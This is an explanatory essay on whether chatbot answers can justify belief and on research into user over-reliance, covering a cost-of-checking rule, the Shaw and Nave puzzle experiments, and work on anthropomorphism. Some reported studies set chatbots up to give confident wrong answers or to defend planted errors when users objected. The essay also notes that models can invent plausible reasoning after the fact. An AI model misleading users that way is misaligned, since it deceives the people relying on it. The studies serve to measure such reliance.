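Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, imagines giving someone made-up directions to a coffee shop on Union Street, where a real one happens to have opened the day before. The directions lead to coffee, but Schneider did not know that the shop was there. She lacked *justification*, and philosophers disagree about what provides it. *Reliabilists* think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. *Internalists* think the believer needs reasons that she is aware of. Schneider argues that chatbots fail both tests, and in the published version (2025) she still holds that they do not confer justification.

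Schneider argues that chatbots are unreliable because they make things up, reproduce biases from their training data, flatter their users and sometimes behave erratically. But reliability depends on how often a source is right, and a list of faults does not show how often they occur. Doctors also misremember things and tell patients what they want to hear, yet a patient can still be justified in believing a doctor who is right often enough. Schneider accepts that any verdict has to be about a particular system, and her comments on GPT-4 describe the version available in August 2024.

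For the internalist test, she lists four things that a user, or an expert the user relies on, would have to be able to tell:

- how the system generated the answer
- where the "reasons" behind it came from
- whether the system was secure from tampering
- how to trace the fault when an answer is wrong

Ordinary users can't trace how a chatbot produced an answer, and experts often can't either. But hardly anyone could do this for a pharmacist. A woman whose pharmacist warns her about ibuprofen doesn't know how the pharmacist's brain retrieved the warning or which lecture it came from. She relies on the pharmacist's degree and licence, and on the fact that pharmacists who give dangerous advice can lose both. On Hardwig's account of expertise, those are good reasons to believe that the pharmacist has good reasons for the warning. It seems fairer to ask for the same kind of evidence about a chatbot,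 though users usually have less of it at present.

Schneider also describes a problem for both tests, which she calls the challenge of *diachronic justification* ("diachronic" means over time). Unlike a pharmacist, who usually changes gradually, a model can change suddenly. When a company changes a model's parameters, the result is technically a different system, and what people have learned about the old one may not apply to the new one.

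Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) object in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that chatbots can produce *epistemia*, a condition in which plausible language takes the place of weighing evidence. Because a chatbot gives people a finished answer, they can feel that they know something without having judged anything. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that epistemia "persists even when systems are factually accurate".

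Quattrociocchi and colleagues base this on seven differences between human judgment and language models. Models start from text rather than perception, and they split that text into fragments, whereas people take in a situation. Models also lack lived experience, motives, an understanding of causes, awareness of their own uncertainty, and any stake in the outcome. The researchers overstate the point about uncertainty. They think a model must always produce an answer, but ChatGPT told Magnus in 2023 that it had no information about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. They could reply that this was just more text, but it was the right text, and it would have stopped a sensible user from forming a false belief.

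A larger difficulty is that a patient who takes a pharmacist's word also skips the work of weighing the evidence. If skipping it were enough for epistemia, most of what anyone knows would count as epistemia. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can answer that the pharmacist has judged the evidence and the chatbot has not. But somebody had judged it before the chatbot answered. Hila's *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that chatbots reliably transmit information for which people have already established the reasons. On this account, the researchers who discovered the interaction between the two drugs weighed the evidence, and the chatbot passes their finding on to the woman. Hila still worries that people who depend on information passed on in this way will lose the habit of understanding things for themselves.

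### The case for believing a reliable source

Schneider illustrates reliabilism with the example of a person who sees an espresso cup in her hand. She knows the cup is there even if she can't explain how vision works. Similarly, parents reasonably believe a thermometer even though it doesn't understand fever. Marchal and colleagues take the same approach to AI, drawing on the reliabilist view that a system doesn't need intentions or an understanding of truth to give people justified answers, so long as it reliably tracks the truth.

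A source doesn't have to understand and believe its own claims for people to learn from them, even when it makes those claims in words, as a chatbot does. If it did, people would have to give up a good deal of what they know. Imagine a shop assistant who thinks all drug warnings are nonsense, but whose manager makes him read the leaflet aloud to every customer. His customers still learn that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. Even Fricker, who denies that station announcements are real testimony, accepts that a passenger who discovers that a machine is making the announcement has no less reason to believe it.

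Lange (2025) explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that refusing to believe a reliable source also has a downside. Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify as *epistemic authorities*. Roughly, an epistemic authority knows much more than the user about a subject and can help her learn about it. For AI, Lange replaces the knowledge condition with being in a better position to get things right.

Suppose a chatbot gets 96% of yes-or-no questions about drug interactions right, the woman gets 70% right from memory, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 32% of the questions, and the chatbot will be right in 91% of those disagreements. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she will get 83% of all the questions right, compared with 96% if she always accepts the chatbot's answer. *Preemptionism* is the view that she should always accept it, replacing her own reasons with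 the authority's verdict.

Lange rejects preemptionism for AI. An authority may have missed something that the user knows, and a good record can make an AI system look infallible when it isn't. A user who discards her own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict also has nothing left to reason with. Lange would have her treat the answer as one weighty reason among others. In practice, she should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but hold back in any of these situations:

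- the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself
- there are signs of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- she has relevant information that the system probably did not consider

If the woman has not told the chatbot that she takes warfarin, she should withhold belief for the last reason. The chatbot may be excellent on whether ibuprofen is safe for most adults, but she needs to know whether it is safe with warfarin.

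These rules suit an AI system that reads chest X-rays, because a hospital can test it on chest X-rays and use it only for those. They are harder to apply to a chatbot that answers questions on all kinds of subjects, since its user has no list of the subjects on which it has proved reliable enough to defer to.

Some philosophers reject the whole idea of artificial authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. They do allow AI a weak kind of authority in certain contexts, according to a summary by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Mizrahi was criticising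 Rico Hauswald, who had defended the possibility of artificial authorities. Hauswald's reply appeared in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in 2026 under the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

Hauswald's title is a good question. A source can become reliable by caring about the truth, but perhaps also through training and testing. Mizrahi could be right that a chatbot deserves none of the respect people owe to an expert, but the woman wants to know whether the tablets will hurt her. For that purpose, a source that is right 99% of the time is better than one that is right 80% of the time, even if people can hold only the second to account.

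### What would make a chatbot trustworthy?

If trust should depend on reliability, someone has to establish that reliability, and users can rarely do so alone. Marchal and colleagues propose three properties that an AI system should have before people trust it as a source of knowledge.

The first condition is *demonstrable competence*. Experts would test a system in each field and set a standard for it to meet before it is widely used there. Besides factual knowledge, the tests would check that the system separates established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and that it keeps its knowledge consistent as the world changes. If it learns that there is a new pope, for instance, it should also update what it says about the Catholic Church's views.

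*Falsifiability* means that the system lays out its evidence and reasoning so that others can prove it wrong. It should show how it weighed conflicting evidence and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. An answer that included "this assumes you take no blood thinners" would alert the woman to the problem even if she had never mentioned warfarin. The explanation must also reflect how the system actually reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues note that current models can produce a plausible line of reasoning for an answer they had already reached.

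*Epistemically virtuous behaviour* includes being truthful, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising a view when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues judge this only by what the system does, so a chatbot could qualify without having a mind.

A system with all three properties would meet much of the internalist's demand for reasons without requiring users to understand neural networks. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems fall short. Models still make false statements and tend to be overconfident. Users can also see only some of what matters. The woman can see whether a chatbot states its assumptions, but not whether its stated reasoning is genuine or how it would score on an exam set by pharmacists.

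### When is an answer worth checking?

Meanwhile, she has an answer on her screen and must decide whether to check it. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the average loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. If she doesn't check, she can expect to lose *p* × *L*. If she checks, and the check catches every error in time, she loses only *c*. Checking therefore pays when

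p × L > c

Suppose the chance of error is 4% and a check takes three minutes.

| Time lost if the answer is wrong | Expected loss without a check | Does a three-minute check pay? | Error rate above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.2 minutes | No | 10% |
| 75 minutes | 3 minutes | Break-even | 4% |
| 10 hours | 24 minutes | Yes | 0.5% |

It is therefore reasonable to accept some answers without checking them, even from a source that is wrong one time in 25. Someone who would lose 30 minutes to each error, and who checked every answer, would spend 75 minutes on checks for each error caught. People also skip worthwhile checks, but that describes their behaviour and is not evidence against the rule.

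Few checks catch every error. A check that catches a share *q* of errors is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose half of one chatbot's errors fall on questions that a second chatbot also gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions. The second chatbot would then expose 70% of the first one's errors. A three-minute check with it would be worthwhile only if more than about 107 minutes were at stake, compared with 75 minutes for a perfect check.

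The loss also depends on which way the chatbot is wrong. If it wrongly warns the woman off ibuprofen, her back will hurt until the pharmacy opens, but if it wrongly tells her the tablets are safe, she could bleed internally. So even if she is equally unsure about the two answers, she has much more reason to check the reassuring one. Suppose she counts the average harm from false reassurance as equal to 500 hours of her time. A ten-minute call to a pharmacist would then be worth making if there were more than a 1 in 3,000 chance that the chatbot was wrong. She can't be that sure of a chatbot, so she should call, and hold off on the tablets until somebody answers.

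### Why users rarely know the chance of error

The woman could decide without knowing *p* because so much was at stake. In less extreme cases, applying the rule requires a realistic figure for *p*, and users rarely have one for the question they are asking.

Published accuracy figures are a starting point, but Magnus argues that no single percentage can describe a chatbot's accuracy, because it depends on the version, the topic and the wording of the question. Marchal and colleagues point out that current tests of factual accuracy mostly use narrow questions based on fixed collections of text. Everyday questions are often less tidy, and the right answers can change.

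Whether a chatbot answers correctly can depend on the wording of the question, even when its average accuracy is high. Suppose a chatbot gets 97% of questions right on a single try, but gets about one in seven wrong at least once when people repeat them or change them slightly. Someone who asks once faces a 3% risk of a wrong answer on average, but she can't tell whether a small change to her question would produce a different answer.

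Even an average error rate for the right subject can mislead. A chatbot with a 4% error rate might get 1% of the easy questions wrong, which make up nine-tenths of the subject, and 31% of the hard ones. If a wrong answer would waste half an hour, a three-minute check is not worthwhile on the easy questions, where the expected loss is 0.3 minutes, but it is on the hard ones, where the expected loss is 9.3 minutes. If a wrong answer would waste ten hours, the check is worthwhile on both.

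A user who doesn't know the error rate *p* can divide the effort of checking by the possible loss to find how high *p* must be for checking to be worthwhile. She can then ask whether the real rate could plausibly be higher. This is enough when the stakes are very low or very high. When they are moderate, she can also look for signs that the question is hard, such as a recent drug or an unusual combination of conditions, or ask again in different words. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right because models often repeat their mistakes.

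Her own experience with the chatbot is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it may seem. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would still answer twenty questions in a row correctly about one time in eight. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 4%, she would need to check about 74 answers to similar questions and find every one correct, and the company might well update the model before she finished. An organisation that tested each new version on several thousand drug questions could give her a much better estimate, which is a practical argument for the competence tests that Marchal and colleagues want.

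## How is over-trust measured, and how common is it?

Researchers usually measure over-trust by giving people a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, without saying when, and counting how many of its wrong answers they accept. In one set of experiments, people followed between 58% and 80% of the wrong answers they had asked for, depending on the conditions. Nobody has a comparable figure for everyday use, because chat records show what people typed next but not whether the answer was right or what they did with it. In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake and rejected good advice because it conflicted with an answer they already had.

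### Two error rates

Over-reliance and under-reliance are both conditional probabilities. The upright bar means "given that":

over-reliance = P(accept | answer wrong)

under-reliance = P(reject | answer right)

Suppose a user asks 100 questions and the chatbot gets 80 right. She accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects four, so her under-reliance is 4/80, or 5%. She also accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 15/20, or 75%. Then the company releases a better model, which gets 96 of the 100 right. She is so impressed that she stops checking and accepts all 100 answers, including the four wrong ones.

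| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts | 76 of 80 | 96 of 96 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 15 of 20 | 4 of 4 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 0% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 100% |
| False beliefs she ends up with | 15 | 4 |

With the newer model, her over-reliance rate is as high as it can be, but she has 11 fewer false beliefs. A high rate therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is making people worse informed. That also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and what people would have believed without it. The rate measures how well users catch the chatbot's mistakes. She catches none of the newer model's four mistakes, so if one is about ibuprofen and warfarin, she will believe it.

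The two rates are most useful together. With the older model, the user accepts 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points, so she has some ability to tell them apart. With the newer model, the gap is zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. A user who only becomes more suspicious will accept fewer wrong answers, but the gap won't grow if her acceptance of right answers falls by the same amount.

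A questionnaire about trust can't replace these measures, because high trust may be deserved and low trust doesn't guarantee caution. In the first of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), one group of students discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. The students were told the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, about a question each student had been unsure of, the adviser still persuaded 61% of them to abandon their original answer, when about 40% might have switched by chance. Afterwards, the students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

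### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total, including a small online sample that repeated the first experiment. Participants tried to solve seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

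Participants with access to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. It included a short explanation with each answer and presented the wrong ones confidently.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. An accurate chatbot therefore raised scores by 25 percentage points, and a faulty one lowered them by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). These averages include problems on which people had a chatbot but never opened it, which was nearly half of them. When people did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The gap is only 13 points, so they were not very good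 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers to 77%, compared with 65% in the group without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

Press reports quote different rates for following wrong answers because the paper gives several. All the rates below, except the one in the last row, are based only on problems where someone opened the chatbot.

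| Share of wrong answers followed | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 79.8% | First experiment |
| 74.6% | Second experiment, no time limit |
| 72.3% | Second experiment, 30 seconds per problem |
| 80.0% | Third experiment, no bonus or feedback |
| 57.7% | Third experiment, with a bonus and feedback |
| 73.2% | All three experiments together |
| About 42% | First experiment, counting wrong answers that nobody asked to see (52.8% × 79.8%) |

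Shaw and Nave call the behaviour *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using it to help one's own reasoning. They stress that this isn't always irrational. But their experiments don't measure scrutiny directly. They count every wrong AI answer that a participant followed as surrender, even if the participant thought about it carefully and found it convincing.

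The chatbot didn't cause all of these mistakes, because its wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway. People without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong, and people with a faulty one got 68% wrong, so about four-fifths of the errors made with the faulty chatbot would probably have happened without it. The 14-point difference is a better estimate of the harm than the 79.8%.

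### Time pressure and money

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every problem except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of right answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice did better than this when it was accurate (71.3% right) and worse when it was faulty (12.1%). The limit did not clearly change how often people followed the wrong answers they saw.

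The third experiment offered some of its 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and told them immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. These people followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80.0% in the group that got neither money nor feedback. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just warier. Shaw and Nave didn't test the money and the feedback separately, so either could explain the difference. Even with both, people got 45.5% right when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2% on the problem where they had no chatbot.

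### Who follows wrong answers most often?

About a third of the people in the second experiment used the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people who had no chatbot. Among those who did use it, people who trusted AI more were more likely to make mistakes. Across all three experiments, when the chatbot gave a wrong answer, a person one standard deviation higher in trust had about four times the odds of following it rather than correcting it.

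Two traits protected people from following wrong answers. One was *need for cognition*, the psychologists' term for enjoying effortful thinking. A score one standard deviation higher roughly halved the odds of following a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were the hardest to persuade. The other trait was intelligence, measured with a two-minute test. A higher score multiplied the odds by 0.37, which means a person who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers would still follow about 60%.

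The result for trust is harder to interpret because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after solving the problems. Trust in AI may have led them to rely on the chatbot, or they may have reported more trust because they had just relied on it.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studies quiz teams that could take advice from AI systems and finds that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used the advice. Some strong teams rejected answers they should have accepted, some weak teams accepted answers they should have rejected, and middling teams struck the best balance.

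### What happens to "I don't know"?

People who don't know an answer can decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in which this was the main measure. Shaw and Nave did not measure it.

All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could write that they didn't know or leave the box blank. Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that it would almost always get wrong. For example, its answer for Monica's vehicle was a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

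In the first experiment the model answered live, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the later experiments used wrong answers saved from the first one. In experiments 2 to 4, half of the participants had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table gives the share of questions on which people suspended judgment.

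| Experiment | People | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: saved answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: payment rule repeated at each question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers appear automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

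In all five experiments, people with the AI almost never said "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for its answer. They also got some questions wrong that they would have got right without it. With no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In experiment 4, about 38% of the responses without AI were wrong, compared with about 92% when the AI's answer was on the screen.

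Confidence, by contrast, was higher among people who could ask the AI. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 29.6 out of 100 if they worked alone and 75.9 if they could ask the AI, about two and a half times as high. The abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled" fits the groups with money at stake, where the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

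Having money at stake made people more careful with the AI. They consulted it on fewer questions (4.93 of the six instead of 5.44 in experiment 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in experiment 3) and got more answers right, though still only 14% to 17%. Money had a weaker effect on suspended judgment, which rose clearly in experiment 3, with or without the AI, but hardly changed in experiment 2. The AI reduced suspended judgment by about the same amount whether or not a wrong answer cost money, contrary to Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that having the AI would weaken the effect of money.

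Under these payment rules, people gain on average from answering only if they have a better than even chance of being right. If the confidence ratings roughly match what people thought their chances were, those with the AI were sensible to answer given what they believed, but they overestimated their chances. People without the AI also answered too often, since their average confidence was 37.7 but they declined only 21% of the questions. In experiment 2, people without the AI would have lost about 8 cents on average over the six questions, and people with it about 38 cents.

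### How far do the film questions generalise?

Marcoccia and colleagues chose film trivia so that the model would fail, which separates the effect of having an answer from the benefit of having a good one. But the participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen for this reason. A person whose usual chatbot is right 95% of the time has some reason to believe its answer about a football kit, and she had no sign in the experiment that this question was different. The experiments had no condition with a reliable AI, so they can't show whether people would have told good answers from bad. If the AI had been right, replacing "I don't know" with its answer would have been an improvement.

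The model was also weaker than the leading ones. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the others right. Ten cents isn't much to lose, and people might be more careful with their health or savings.

Marcoccia and colleagues counted blanks and random typing as suspended judgment, along with "I don't know". But some people earning 30 pence for a survey may have left a box empty because they couldn't be bothered, and an AI answer gave them something easy to type. This might explain part of the fall in suspended judgment, but not the rise in confidence.

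### Errors planted in ordinary tasks

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks than trivia and puzzles, which take a minute or two. They gave 77 people 15 minutes for each task and recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. Participants ranked 15 objects by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and instructed it to defend the errors if anyone objected.

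For the article and trip tasks, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in a person's final work. For the ranking task, they compared each person's performance with and without the chatbot. People with low over-reliance scores tended to read the task before using the chatbot, and they edited what they pasted. In the trip task, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, compared with one to three times for people with low scores. In the ranking task, people with high scores went back to the chatbot before placing each object.

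One group of nine people with high scores did have doubts. They paused and typed objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?", then gave in when the chatbot produced a reason. One participant wrote that it "convinced me". Their doubts helped them little because they raised them with the same chatbot that had made the mistake.

These patterns are correlations, and some rest on only a handful of people. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot, and acknowledge that the time limit may have encouraged even people who didn't trust the chatbot much to copy from it. Leaving a topic out of the summary also gets the same score as spotting the error in that topic.

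### People also reject good answers

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers have paid less attention to under-reliance, although it can do as much harm. If a chatbot correctly warns the woman with back pain against ibuprofen and she takes it anyway, she could bleed as badly as if it had told her the tablets were safe.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence, combining ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The participants included dermatologists looking for skin cancer, doctors examining colonoscopies, and members of the public judging whether videos were fake. When the AI correctly disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, an under-reliance rate of 66%. When the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, people kept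 their own answer 80% of the time, an over-reliance rate of 20%. These rates are almost the reverse of what Shaw and Nave found.

The contrast arises partly because the 66% and the 20% cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The AI was right in 77% of all cases and wrong in 23%, and in about 10% the person had already made the same mistake. Assuming everyone who already agreed with the AI kept their answer, the rates across all cases are very different.

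| | Only cases where they first disagreed | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 66% | About 18% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20% | About 55% |

Both columns are correct. The first measures how people respond when AI contradicts them, and the second measures how often their final answer matches the AI's. An over-reliance rate is hard to interpret unless the study explains which of these it means.

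The rest of the contrast probably comes from differences in the situation. The people in Berger and colleagues' data had formed their own view before they considered the AI's, and most of the systems gave only a verdict or a probability, without conversation. People often go to a chatbot because they don't have a view yet. It would be a mistake to apply the 34% to the woman with back pain, who has only a guess about ibuprofen, though it may fit a doctor who has already made a diagnosis.

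An AI's agreement can also make people stick to a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when a team had the wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, the team's under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Over-reliance, defined in the paper as giving up a right answer for a wrong one, stayed much lower, though it passed 10% when the AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures how often people reject right advice and accept wrong advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and in about two-thirds of those trials the advice was right. Overall, they rejected 28% of the right advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice. One version of the interface raised acceptance of right advice from 68% to 77% compared with another, but it also raised acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 65%. The gap between the two acceptance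 rates stayed at about 12 points, so people followed the AI more often but were no better at telling when its advice was right.

### Do laboratory rates carry over to everyday use?

Even if these rates carry over, the harm may be smaller with chatbots that are wrong less often. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and the one in the film experiments was almost always wrong. If people follow 80% of the wrong answers they see, a chatbot that is wrong 50% of the time would leave them with 40 false beliefs per 100 answers, while one that is wrong 4% of the time would leave them with about three. However, the share of wrong answers people follow could rise as chatbots improve, because people tend to examine an automated aid less closely once they trust it.

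People in everyday life also have options that many participants lacked. Liu and colleagues did not allow web searches during the article task, and people in a laboratory cannot sleep on a decision or ask a relative who is a nurse. Everyday decisions often have higher stakes too, and in Shaw and Nave's third experiment even 20 cents, together with feedback, made a difference.

There is reason to expect more over-trust outside the laboratory, because feedback on advice there often comes late or never. A person who follows bad pension advice may not find out for 20 years, and may then blame the market. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the right answer after each conversation were persuaded 67% of the time by an adviser that had always been right and 21% of the time by one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%,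 so a bad record no longer made an adviser less persuasive.

Direct studies of real users would settle more of this, but Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found few of them when they reviewed research relevant to the chatbots that airlines, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They separate three things that other researchers often treat as one: whether a user suspects that an answer is wrong, whether she checks it, and whether the answer affects what she does. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured the third, and few measured suspicion. If a user avoids a mistake, a study that measures only her actions can't show whether she noticed the error or never used the answer.

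Blanchard and colleagues also describe a randomised study by Bean and others in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. On their own, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. The study used older models, including GPT-4o. Over-reliance can't be the main problem, because anyone who had repeated the models' own best answers would have done very well. Some users may have rejected good suggestions, and others may never have received them because they left out a symptom.

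In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied the largest set of real conversations. They used a language model to classify how users replied to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something checkable. Users visibly questioned 28.7% of these answers, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing them, and carried on after the rest.

The 71% figure can't be treated as a rate of over-reliance, because Biswas and Lin don't know which answers were right, and carrying on is the correct response to a right answer. They also couldn't see whether users checked answers in another tab, and they left out answers that got no reply. The users had shared their conversations publicly or agreed to have them collected, so they may not be typical. A visible question isn't necessarily a successful check either, since a user who asks "Are you sure?" is still relying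 on the same chatbot.

How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people had begun by asking for technical help (14%) or information (12%) than for help with writing (5%). Technical users may question answers more because they find out quickly that an answer was wrong when their code won't run.

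## Does a human-like manner mislead users?

A human-like manner usually makes a chatbot seem more like a person, but it doesn't reliably make people trust it more. Suppose the woman who takes warfarin mentions her back, and the chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry, that sounds miserable!" before it answers her question about ibuprofen. The sympathy has no bearing on whether the answer is right, but many researchers worry that it will make her readier to believe it. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, put the usual view plainly: the more people attribute human traits to chatbots, the more they tend to trust the responses. (Attributing human traits to something that isn't human is called *anthropomorphism*.)

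The worry depends on four steps:

1. Human-like cues, such as the word "I" or a warm tone, lead her to attribute human traits to the chatbot.
2. Some of what she then believes about it is false, for instance that it cares what happens to her.
3. Those beliefs make her trust it more.
4. Because she trusts it more, she accepts wrong answers that she would otherwise have rejected.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. She might enjoy the chatbot's company and know exactly what it is, or believe that it cares about her and still think it a poor judge of medicines. Experiments provide good evidence that cues affect how human a chatbot seems. Many people also say false or unsupported things about chatbots, though it is less clear how many believe what they say. The evidence that seeming human raises trust is mixed and mostly correlational, but in one experiment that counted wrong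 answers directly, people agreed with more of them when the chatbot was warm. Even researchers who warn about the risks of human-like AI, such as Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues in *All Too Human?*, accept that its effects are often benign.

### Why people treat a program like a person

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple chatbot that mostly turned people's statements into questions. Users readily believed it understood them, which Weizenbaum later called "powerful delusional thinking". Researchers now use the term *ELIZA effect* for attributing more understanding or empathy to a program than its workings justify.

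*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations for why people anthropomorphise. One is that humans may have evolved to see minds and intentions too readily, because an animal that mistakes a bush for a predator loses only a little time, while the opposite mistake can kill it. It takes very little to trigger this tendency. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched a few geometric shapes move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

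Conversation adds another reason, because people have to think about a speaker's mind to work out what the speaker means. If the woman asks her pharmacist about ibuprofen and he replies, "Are you on anything else?", she has to infer that he wants to know whether another medicine might interact with the tablets. When a chatbot asks her the same thing, she interprets the question in the same way, as if somebody had a reason for asking. She could hardly hold a conversation otherwise, so using a chatbot well involves some inference about intentions.

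Freire and colleagues propose the name "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text without enough evidence for one, much as people see faces in clouds. They suspect that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. But people don't respond to all machines this way. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) mention a recent attempt to replicate well-known findings that people treat computers as social beings. It found much less of the effect with familiar desktop computers, perhaps because they were no longer new. If the effect depends on novelty, people may come to treat chatbots less socially too.

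Developers also add human-like cues. Heersmink and colleagues point out that chatbots refer to themselves as "I", that ChatGPT's words appear one after another as if someone were typing, and that the delay before an answer can feel like thinking.

### Which beliefs about a chatbot are false?

Some common beliefs about chatbots are plainly false, while philosophers and scientists still argue about others.

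| Belief | Is it false? | How it could mislead the woman with back pain |
|---|---|---|
| It is a person | Yes | She may assume that a trained adviser has read her question |
| It cares what happens to her | No good evidence that it feels concern, and false if she thinks somebody will worry about her tomorrow | She may assume that it would have warned her of any danger |
| It stands behind its claims | Yes, though a company might | She may assume that it has something to lose by being wrong |
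| It can report how it reached its answer | Often | She may take an invented explanation as proof of a careful check |
| It understands her question | Disputed | She may assume that it has noticed what she left out |
| It is conscious | Disputed | Perhaps not at all |

Peters (2026) reports in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, though some call the evidence inconclusive. Somebody who is certain that a chatbot is conscious has gone beyond the evidence, but her belief is harder to disprove than the belief that the chatbot is human. Whether a chatbot understands anything depends partly on what "understand" means. If it gives good advice in reply to a badly worded question, it has understood the question in one ordinary sense.

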